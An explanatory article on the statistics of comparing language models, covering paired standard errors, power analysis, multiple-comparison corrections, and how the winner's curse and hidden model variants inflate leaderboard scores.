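To compare two models, an evaluator should give both the same questions, subtract one model's score from the other's on each question, and calculate the uncertainty of the average difference from those results. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, and the subtraction cancels out this shared difficulty. Many people instead check whether the two models' intervals overlap, which misses many real differences.

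Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 360 | 40 |
| A wrong | 25 | 75 |

A scores 80% and B scores 77%, so A leads by 3 points.

### Why overlap is the wrong test

The Gaussian 95% intervals, 76.5% to 83.5% for A and 73.3% to 80.7% for B, overlap and would separate only if A led by more than 7.2 points, which is 1.96 times the sum of the two standard errors. Requiring the intervals to separate is too strict, because chance rarely pushes two scores that far in opposite directions at once. If the models had taken separate tests, a lead of 5.1 points would be significant at the 5% level. With both models answering the same questions, 3.1 points would be enough.

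In simulations for *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals for two equal populations overlapped 99.5% of the time, whereas a test at the 5% level should find no difference in 95% of such cases. Intervals at the 84% level came closest to that 95% rate. This is because the standard error of a difference between separate samples includes a factor of √2, and 1.96/√2 is 1.39, the multiplier for an interval of about 83%.

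That trick doesn't work for models tested on the same questions. For A and B, the right level would be about 61%, and another pair would need a different one, so no single set of error bars works for every comparison on a chart.

Intervals that don't overlap are more informative. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to health surveys, points out that the p-value is below 5% when two intervals don't overlap, but can also be below 5% when they do. The p-value is the probability that two equally good models would show a gap at least this large. Intervals that don't overlap still imply a p-value below 5% when both models answer the same questions, because the standard error of the difference can never exceed the sum of the two models' standard errors.

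### The paired standard error

For each question, let d be +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of d is A's lead. Its variance on a single question is

Var(d) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is the share of questions that both models get right minus the product of their scores, or 0.72 − 0.80 × 0.77 = 0.104. The variance of the per-question difference is then 0.160 + 0.177 − 0.208 = 0.129, and the standard error of the lead is √(0.129/500), or 1.6 points. Without the covariance, the standard error would be √(0.337/500), or 2.6 points.

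With right-or-wrong scoring, the disagreements alone give the same answer:

SE (paired) = √[ (share of disagreements − lead²) / n ] = √[ (65/500 − 0.03²) / 500 ]

The paired 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points, with a p-value of about 6%. The unpaired interval runs from −2.1 to 8.1 points, with a p-value of about 25%. Even with pairing, A's lead is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

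*McNemar's test* uses only the 65 disagreements and calculates how often 65 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 25. The result is between 6% and 8%, depending on the version of the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that McNemar's test, the paired bootstrap and the paired standard error all give nearly the same result on large benchmarks.

For partial credit, Miller gives a formula that uses the correlation r between the two models' question scores:

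SE (paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

Here r is 0.62. If the questions come in clusters, the evaluator should calculate a clustered standard error from the differences.

A paired comparison requires each model's results on each question. A reader who knows only that the models scored 80% and 77% can't tell whether they disagreed on 15 questions or on 215, so the paired standard error could be anything from 0.8 to 2.9 points. The *evalci* reanalysis of a table of MMLU scores had to use an unpaired test because only the totals were public.

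### The probability that A is better

The Bayesian version combines the same four counts with a uniform Dirichlet prior, which gives a Dirichlet(361, 41, 26, 76) posterior. Each draw from the posterior gives four probabilities. Subtracting the probability that only B is right from the probability that only A is right gives one possible value of A's true lead. The share of draws in which this value is positive is the probability that A is better.

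Without pairing, the evaluator draws A's accuracy from Beta(401, 101) and B's from Beta(386, 116), independently, and subtracts.

| | 95% credible interval for A's lead, in points | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | −0.2 to 6.2 | 97% |
| Unpaired | −2.1 to 8.1 | 88% |

The 97% is the probability that A has the higher *population score*, not the share of questions on which A will beat B. On a new question, there is about an 8% chance that only A is right, a 5% chance that only B is right, and an 87% chance that both are right or both are wrong.

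The 97% also depends on a prior under which large differences are as plausible as small ones. Suppose A is B with a small change to its prompt, and similar changes in the past moved the score by about one point in either direction. With a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of one point, the probability that A is better falls to about 84%, and the best estimate of its lead falls from 3 points to 0.8.

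### What happens on small tests

Bowyer and colleagues also tested intervals for the difference between two models' accuracies, again with 3 to 100 questions. For the paired case, they drew each model's true accuracy from a uniform distribution and drew a correlation that was usually positive. They generated pairs of correlated normal variables and counted an answer as right if its variable was above zero.

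On small tests, the Gaussian and bootstrap intervals contained the true difference too rarely, with or without pairing. A Bayesian method that modelled the correlation had close to the right coverage. Bowyer and colleagues consider the simpler unpaired Bayesian interval a reasonable alternative.

The Bayesian method again had an advantage because it assumed the distribution that generated the data. When Bowyer and colleagues fixed the true accuracies instead, the Bayesian method did better than the paired Gaussian interval if the models' accuracies were far apart, but about the same if they were equal. It therefore helps least when the models are equally good, which is when the main risk is wrongly claiming that one is better.

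In simulations of models with unpaired results, the Gaussian interval for the difference again did badly on small tests. *Fisher's exact test*, a standard method for comparing two proportions, guarantees coverage for the ratio of the two models' odds of being right, but its intervals were very wide. With ten questions, 17% of the intervals were infinitely wide.

Arawjo found that the paired Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. In his simulations, a Bayesian test apparently based on the same method found a difference between equally good models 2% of the time with 20 items and 9% of the time with 100.

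This probably happens because the method reweights 10,000 draws from the prior, as Bowyer and colleagues' model for clusters does, and fewer of those draws fit as the data grows. For A and B on 500 questions, a rough calculation suggests that the weighted sample is equivalent to only about two draws. Many more draws would help, but the Dirichlet posterior avoids the problem because we can draw from it directly.

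In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval had worst-case coverage of 92%, compared with 89% for the Bayesian method, and ran about 80 times faster. For p-values, he recommends the "mid-p" version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and so is less conservative than the exact test.

### Noise from questions and noise from answers

The variance of a difference splits between questions and answers in the same way as that of a single score. If p_A and p_B are the models' success probabilities on a question, the variance of the difference with K answers per question is

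[ Var(p_A − p_B) + (E[p_A(1 − p_A)] + E[p_B(1 − p_B)]) / K ] / n

The first term is small if the same questions are hard for both models. Pairing does not affect the other terms, because the randomness in one model's answers is unrelated to the randomness in the other's.

Wang measured these parts for more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of graded answers. The data included one result per task for systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and about 1,000 answers to each question in MATH500. He calculated the paired standard error for every pair, split it into its two sources where there were repeated answers, and plotted the results to see whether pairs on the same benchmark showed similar patterns. He left out pairs whose scores were more than five standard errors apart, because it was already clear which model was better.

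They did mostly behave alike. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference was close to the standard error of one model's score, rather than √2 times as large. For A and B, using one model's standard error as the estimate gives 1.8 points, and the actual figure is 1.6. This estimate is useful when a paper publishes only total scores, but it can fail for an unusual pair of models or for multiple-choice scores near random guessing.

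Wang also found that once he paired the models, the answers usually contributed more noise than the questions. On MATH500, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half that from the answers. It was about a sixth for two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified.

This makes averaging several answers much more useful for comparisons than for single population scores, where Zhou and colleagues found little benefit. The table shows what Wang's ratios imply for a difference, with one answer per question as 100%:

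| Standard error from questions, relative to answers | 4 answers | 16 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 79% | 73% | 71% |
| One half (roughly MATH500) | 63% | 50% | 45% |
| One sixth (SWE-bench, related models) | 52% | 30% | 16% |

In the SWE-bench experiment, one model led the other by 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and by 3.5 when Wang averaged results over five consecutive training checkpoints. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, he estimates that a typical pair of models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing or averaging, by 8 points with either one, and by 2 to 4 points with both.

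If new questions are easy to get, adding them is better than collecting repeated answers to the same questions. For the MATH500 ratio, 2,000 questions answered once give a standard error about a fifth smaller than 500 questions answered four times. Averaging repeated answers is useful when evaluators can't get more questions, as is usual with a published benchmark.

The main source of noise also depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the answers contributed more noise than the questions at a temperature of 0.8, but less at 0.2. Wang studied only tests that grade answers as correct or incorrect, and did not adjust for clusters.

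Neither source of noise includes differences between training runs. Wang compared models that differed only in their random training seed, and on one benchmark these pairs showed significant differences more often than chance would explain. A significant lead therefore shows that one trained model beats another, but not that its training method is better. Comparing the methods requires several training runs of each.

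### How many questions are enough?

The *power* of a test is the probability that it finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. To detect a true difference δ, Miller's formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference on one question, after averaging any repeated answers. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

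For models like A and B, V is 0.129, so detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,130 questions. If each model answered a different set of questions, V would be 0.337 and each set would need about 2,940 questions. On the 500 questions A and B answered, a true 3-point lead would reach significance only 46% of the time.

Miller's own example also uses a difference of 3 points. He assumes that each model's success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that their correlation is 0.5, and that the answers add no noise. He calculates that 969 questions are needed and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. But these assumptions make V equal to 1/12, not the 1/9 he uses, so the correct number is 727. If each model gives one random answer per question, V rises to 5/12 and the number to about 3,630. Therefore, 1,000 questions is more than necessary for the case he describes,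 but too few for an ordinary test with one sampled answer per question.

The same slip affects his example of repeated answers on a 198-question test. Going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 points to 6.8, not from 13.2 to 7.5, the figures he gave. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats his figures.

With one answer per question, V is roughly the share of questions on which the models disagree. These are the smallest differences, in points, that a test can detect with 80% power:

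| Questions | 5% disagreement | 13% disagreement | 30% disagreement | Separate tests, 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 10.1 | 15.3 | 15.8 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The "none" is there because two models can't differ by more points than the percentage of questions they disagree on. With 100 questions and five disagreements, even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 6%.

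*PolyRoute* (2026), a test of how well systems route requests in twelve languages, has 322 items. Its top five fine-tuned systems disree on only 3.6% of items on average. At a stricter 1% significance level, the smallest detectable difference among them is 3.6 points, which is more than the largest gap of 2.8. A single language has about 26 items, so the smallest detectable difference is 34 points for systems that disagree on a quarter of them. Such systems can't be more than 25 points apart, so there are too few items to rank them by language, and *PolyRoute* doesn't do so.

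The size of a model's lead is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is that the model is better. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a 3.0-point gain from one technique was stronger evidence of improvement than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of questions, because the first technique changed fewer answers.

An evaluator planning a test can estimate V from a small pilot or from an earlier pair of models. If neither is available, Wang's rule of thumb is to use p(1 − p), where p is the expected accuracy. If the questions are clustered, the evaluator should multiply n by the design effect of the differences.

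### A detectable difference may not matter

With enough questions, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If two models disagree on 13% of 50,000 questions, a lead of half a percentage point is 3.1 standard errors. Whether that lead justifies switching models depends on their prices and on how serious their errors are.

It helps to choose the smallest difference worth acting on before running the test. Suppose switching from B to A would be worthwhile only if A were at least 2 points better. Under the paired posterior, the probability that A is at least that much better is about 73%, which is more useful for the decision than the 97% probability that A is better at all.

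A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two models are equally good. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compares a simple classifier with a fine-tuned transformer on 546 cases. The transformer scored 1.3 points higher, but the difference was not significant, and the paper calls the simple classifier a "statistically defensible" and far cheaper alternative. However, the counts of disagreements between the models imply a 95% interval for the difference that runs from 1.7 points in favour of the simple classifier to 4.3 points in favour of the transformer. The simple classifier may still be the right choice because it is cheaper, but the test doesn't rule out that it is 4 points worse.

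Small tests also exaggerate the differences that reach significance. Suppose A's true lead over B is one point. On 500 questions, a lead must be at least 3.1 points to be significant. A would show a lead that large about 9% of the time, and it would always be more than three times the true lead.

Averaging many answers creates another problem, which Wang illustrates with two models answering 100 true-or-false questions. One has a 60% chance of being right on each question, and the other has a 61% chance. With enough repeated answers, we can be certain that the second model has the higher average. But if each model could answer many times and report its most common answer, both would score 100%. The average is the right metric if the product generates one answer per question, but not if it generates many and reports the most common one.

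### When many pairs are compared

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about two false findings on average. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons. *Holm's method* is less strict but gives the same protection against making any false findings. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 5%.

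In the Bangla study, two language models disagreed on 23 cases, split 17 to 6, which gives a p-value of 3.5%. This was the second smallest of four p-values, so Holm's method multiplies it by three. The adjusted p-value is 10%, so the difference is no longer significant.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests 13 models on 413 questions and compares each model with the one ranked just below it. Two of the 12 differences are significant before correcting for multiple comparisons, with p-values of 0.1% and 0.6%. Holm's method raises these to about 1.3% and 6.6%, so only the first remains significant.

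Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small differences harder to detect. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study with 37 models and therefore 666 pairs, this correction raises the smallest effect detectable with 100 observations from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Getting back to 0.28 would take about three times as many observations.

More elaborate corrections use the fact that comparisons on shared questions are related. Arawjo recommends one of these, the Romano–Wolf procedure, for tests with at least 30 items. In his simulations with right-or-wrong scores, it separated the best model from all the others only slightly more often than Bonferroni did (23% of the time, compared with 21%). For intervals, he recommends the *Šidák correction*, which raises the confidence level of each interval so that all of them together have 95% coverage. With 12 pairs, each interval needs a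 level of about 99.6%.

An evaluator who planned a single comparison in advance, such as the new version of a model against the old one, doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. One who tried 20 prompts and reports only the best against the baseline has made 20 comparisons and should correct for all of them.

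## How far can the order of a leaderboard be trusted?

The order of a leaderboard is usually much less reliable than the printed ranks suggest. Every score depends partly on luck, and the models near the top tend to have had good luck as well as high ability. The leader's score is therefore too high on average, and models with similar scores would often swap places on another sample of questions.

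### The winner's curse

Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80% and answer the same 500 questions. Each model's score is unbiased, with a standard error of 1.8 points. But the leaderboard sorts the ten scores, and sorting puts the luckiest model first. If the models' luck is unrelated, these are the average scores by position:

| Position | Average score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
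| 1 | 82.8% | 80% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 80% |
| 3 | 81.2% | 80% |
| 5 | 80.2% | 80% |
| 10 | 77.2% | 80% |

The leader seems to be 5.5 points better than the last-place model, although all ten are equally good. On 500 new questions its expected score is 80%, so it would seem to have got worse. This is the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions for oil leases, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the amount of oil. For the same reason, a 95% interval around the top score contains the leader's true accuracy in only about 78% of such tests.

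Real models share much of this luck because they tend to get the same questions wrong, and shared luck doesn't change the order. If the ten models' scores have a correlation of 0.6, the leader's score is 1.7 points too high on average instead of 2.8. With 100 tied models and the same correlation, it is 2.8 points too high on average.

The winner's curse inflates the top score noticeably only when models are close in accuracy. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models and 500 tasks. If the true accuracies are 50% and 50.5%, the winning score is 1.2 percentage points too high on average, and the worse model wins 43% of the time. If they are 50% and 60%, the inflation is less than a hundredth of a point.

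### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails at ties

Bootstrapping the whole leaderboard underestimates the inflation in the winner's score when the models' true scores are equal. This method draws 500 tasks with replacement, ranks the models again, and measures how far the new winner's score exceeds its original score. Because the observed scores differ even though the true ones don't, the luckiest model starts every resample a point or two ahead. It wins too often, and the resamples have less competition than the original test had. A larger test doesn't help, because these leads and the noise shrink at the same rate.

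Xu and colleagues use the *m-out-of-N bootstrap*, which draws only m of the N tasks. The scores in a smaller resample are noisier by a factor of √(N/m), but the head starts stay the same size, so chance can more easily overturn them. The method works like this:

1. Draw m tasks with replacement, keeping all the models' results on each task together.
2. Rank the models by their scores on these tasks.
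3. For the model in position k, subtract its score on the full test from its score on the resample.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, average the differences, and scale the result back to the noise level of the full test.

As a formula:

adjustment for position k = √(m/N) × average of (resample score − full-test score)

Each leaderboard position has an adjustment that applies to whichever model holds it. That model's adjusted score is its original score minus the adjustment. If models tie on the full test, each gets the average of the adjustments for the positions they occupy.

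Xu and colleagues prove that this removes the main part of the inflation, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and leaves a remainder that shrinks faster. The proof requires m to grow with N while m/N falls towards zero. In practice they set m to N^0.9, which is 268 for a test with 500 tasks. The resampled scores are then only 1.37 times as noisy as the originals, so the correction only partly removes the effect of the head starts.

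### Rank probabilities and tiers

The same resamples show how stable the order is. The *rank probability matrix* has a row for each model and a column for each rank, and each entry is the share of resamples in which that model had that rank. A model's 80% *rank interval* runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its ranks across the resamples.

To form *tiers*, Xu and colleagues go down the leaderboard and add each model to the current tier as long as all the rank intervals in that tier have at least one rank in common. A model that would break this rule starts a new tier.

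They applied all this to SWE-bench Verified as it stood in February 2026, with 173 entries and 500 programming tasks. Each entry combines a language model with agent software. These were the top seven:

| Position | Score | Adjustment, in points | Share of resamples in first place | 80% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (tied) | 79.2% | 0.90 | 30.5% and 29.0% | 1–6 |
| 3 | 78.8% | 0.60 | 26.4% | 1–7 |
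| 4 | 77.4% | 0.69 | not listed | 2–13 |
| 5–7 (tied) | 76.8% | 0.63 | not listed | 3–15 or 3–16 |

The two leaders have an adjusted score of 78.3%. The third entry solved only two fewer tasks and came first almost as often. The top tier has 13 entries.

During 2025 the highest score on this leaderboard rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The comparison with 0.9 is a bit loose, because the previous leader's score was inflated too and the 0.9 comes from a later and larger field. Even so, none of the seven increases could pass an exact McNemar test. Scores on 500 tasks move in steps of 0.2 points, so each increase was a net gain of at most four tasks, and even a 4–0 split has a p-value of 12.5%.

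Results for other benchmarks varied a lot:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Adjustment to the top score, in points | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench Airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 1.50 | 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 0.53 | 3 |
| Tau2-Bench Telecom | 114 | 7 | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |

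The adjustment exceeded one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks, and 12 had more than one model in the top tier. The number of tasks affects the size of the adjustment most, but a clear leader's score needs little adjustment even on a benchmark with few tasks, such as Telecom.

### Does the adjustment work?

Xu and colleagues tested the adjustment on real data by splitting each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the adjustment on one half, then looked up the chosen models' scores on the other half. The average error across the 14 benchmarks fell from 2.38 points to 0.73 for first place, and by about half for positions two to five.

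The adjustment brought the leader's score closer to the held-out score on 12 of the 14 individual benchmarks. It increased the error on the other two, Telecom and the pooled LiveBench score, where the leader is well ahead and so there was little inflation to remove. On LiveBench instruction following, 3.2 of the 7.8 points of inflation remained after the adjustment. The 200 splits of each benchmark reuse the same tasks, so the results are closer to 14 independent observations than to 2,800.

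A simulation provided a second check, with true scores that were known. Xu and colleagues fitted a model with abilities and shared task difficulties to the SWE-bench Verified results, and generated 100 artificial leaderboards from it. These are the errors in the winner's score, in points:

| Method | Average error | Typical size of error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | +1.41 | 1.97 |
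| m-out-of-N bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinking scores towards the average (empirical Bayes) | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated half-splits | +0.06 | 1.64 |

The ordinary bootstrap is worse than the new method, but it still removes about two thirds of the inflation. The last column seems more important for a reader. Even after the best correction, the winner's score is typically off by about 1.5 points, so an adjusted score still needs an interval. The error remains because the correction subtracts the average effect of luck, and a particular winner may have been more or less lucky than average.

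### What the method assumes

The proof assumes that models within a tier are exactly equal and that real gaps separate the tiers, which Xu and colleagues describe as an idealization. When the gaps are about as large as the noise, the method can correct too much or too little. In the example with true accuracies of 50% and 60%, it subtracts 0.18 points although almost no correction is needed.

Nobody has a principled way to choose the resample size, m, for a given leaderboard. In simulations, small values worked best when all the models were tied, and large values worked best when they were far apart. The default's error was within 8% of the best choice's unless all the models were tied. With 100 tied models, it was about 50% larger.

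The resample size can change the adjustment considerably. For first place alone on SWE-bench Verified, before averaging over the tie, the adjustment is 1.12 points with the default of 268 tasks and 1.91 with 12 tasks. For the pooled LiveBench score it goes from 0.12 to 2.58, although small resamples are a poor choice there because the leader is so far ahead. The default gives the smallest adjustment on all 14 benchmarks. Xu and colleagues call this conservative, but someone deciding whether to pay for the top model might consider a larger adjustment more cautious.

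The 30% for each SWE-bench leader is the share of 268-task resamples in which that entry came first, not the probability that it is the best entry. A 268-task test also produces a less stable order than a 500-task test.

**Independent tasks.** When Xu and colleagues let tasks from the same repository vary together, the adjustment for first place hardly changed (1.16 points), but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four. The smaller tier isn't evidence of a more certain order, because cluster methods are unreliable with only 12 repositories, and this version also kept the noise at the level of the full test, which narrows the rank intervals for a reason unrelated to repositories. On Telecom, grouping the tasks by three types of issue raised the adjustment from 0.18 points to 1.05.

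This method doesn't resolve the order of two models in the same tier, but they aren't necessarily equally good. The fourth SWE-bench entry is in the top tier even though its rank interval excludes first place. The top tier has 24 entries with 95% rank intervals and 29 with 99% intervals. A buyer choosing between two models in the same tier should compare them directly, since a paired test may detect a difference between them.

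Adding tasks would help with all of these problems, but slowly. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the inflation to half a point.

### Choosing the best prompt on the test questions

The resampling method covers only the models on the leaderboard, so it does not account for any selection a developer made before submitting, for example by trying many prompts on the test questions and reporting the best result.

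In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using software to generate candidate prompts for each model. The best prompt's score on the evaluation questions was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference score, depending on the subject and the search method.

Luck explains only part of that gap. The reference score is an average over the candidates with nearly equal weights, so a prompt that scored 40% counts only about 11% more than one that scored 30%. The best prompt may really be better than this average, and any such advantage is part of the gap.

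Another of their baselines gives a fairer comparison. It picks the best prompt on half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages the result over ten random splits. The usual practice of picking and scoring on the same questions gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. This gap is probably closer to the true size of the winner's curse here, and still enough to turn a small loss into an apparent gain.

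### Hidden model variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many model variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

In a small experiment, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to a leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The reported margins of error were about 20 points each way, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, but some of that gap may be a real difference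 in quality.

How large does a published lead have to be if the developer may have picked the best of k variants? *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* answers this for a lead over one fixed rival. The worst case for a false claim is that every variant is exactly as good as the rival. The probability that the best of them still leads by more than z standard errors is then

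E{ 1 − Φ[ (z − √r H) / √(1 − r) ]ᵏ }

Here H is the luck that all the variants' leads share. It follows a standard normal distribution, and E is the average over H. The correlation between two variants' leads is r. Once H is fixed, the leads are independent, so the probability that all k leads stay below z is the probability for one lead raised to the kth power.

With a high correlation, the variants get lucky on the same questions, and picking the best one adds little. The table shows the lead needed for significance at the 5% level (one-sided) with 27 variants, when each variant's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's:

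| Correlation between the variants' scores | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18 |
| No assumption (Bonferroni) | 2.90 | 27 |

A single model tested once needs a lead of only 1.64. If the correlations differ between pairs of variants, the calculation has to use the lowest correlation. A group of near-identical variants with one unusual member has a high average correlation, but the unusual member still gives the developer another chance at a lucky score.

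The correlation also has to be calculated for the score that determines the ranking. In one family of five fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.90 across all the individual questions pooled together, but 0.46 for the average of the two benchmarks, because the smaller benchmark accounted for 91% of the variance in that average. Using 0.90 by mistake would lower the required lead from about 2.7 standard errors to 2.2. On Chatbot Arena, where each model gets its own set of votes, scores of models from the same company had a correlation close to zero, so each private variant gives the company almost a full extra chance at a high score.

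### When nobody knows how many variants there were

Outsiders don't know how many hidden variants there were or how similar they were. For each assumed correlation, the paper therefore calculates the largest number of variants, k, at which the published lead is still significant. These values form a *sensitivity curve*.

The model in first place on an archived version of the Open LLM Leaderboard led by 2.61 standard errors. If its variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, its claim to first place would hold with up to 17 variants, or only eight after allowing for errors in the other estimated inputs. At a correlation of 0.86, these limits rise to 165 and 30. For the claim to hold with 27 variants under the stricter calculation, the correlation must be at least 0.85. In the 12 public model families that the paper examined on this leaderboard, the lowest correlation between any two members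 of a family ranged from 0.57 to 0.79. This makes the claim doubtful if there were 27 variants, but doesn't refute it, because models in a private family could be more alike and nobody has shown that there were 27.

Hidden selection hardly matters for most of the leaderboard. In the paper's tests of 394 claims that a model is better than the next one below it from another developer, 391 weren't significant even with no hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. With 395 models on one scale, most neighbours are bound to have close scores, so these results are little evidence of whether the first model is better than the fiftieth. Of the three significant leads, one stops being significant with three variants, and one is still significant with 27 under the Bonferroni correction.

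The curve's guarantee holds only if the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any benchmark results, rather than building each new variant on the scores of the previous ones. The paper suggests that leaderboards ask developers for the number of variants and a record of how they chose them, though a declared number proves little on its own. Singh and colleagues want stricter rules that would require every result to be published permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time.

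Leaderboards could also score the chosen model again on questions that played no part in the choice. The winner's curse doesn't affect that second score, however many variants the developer tried.
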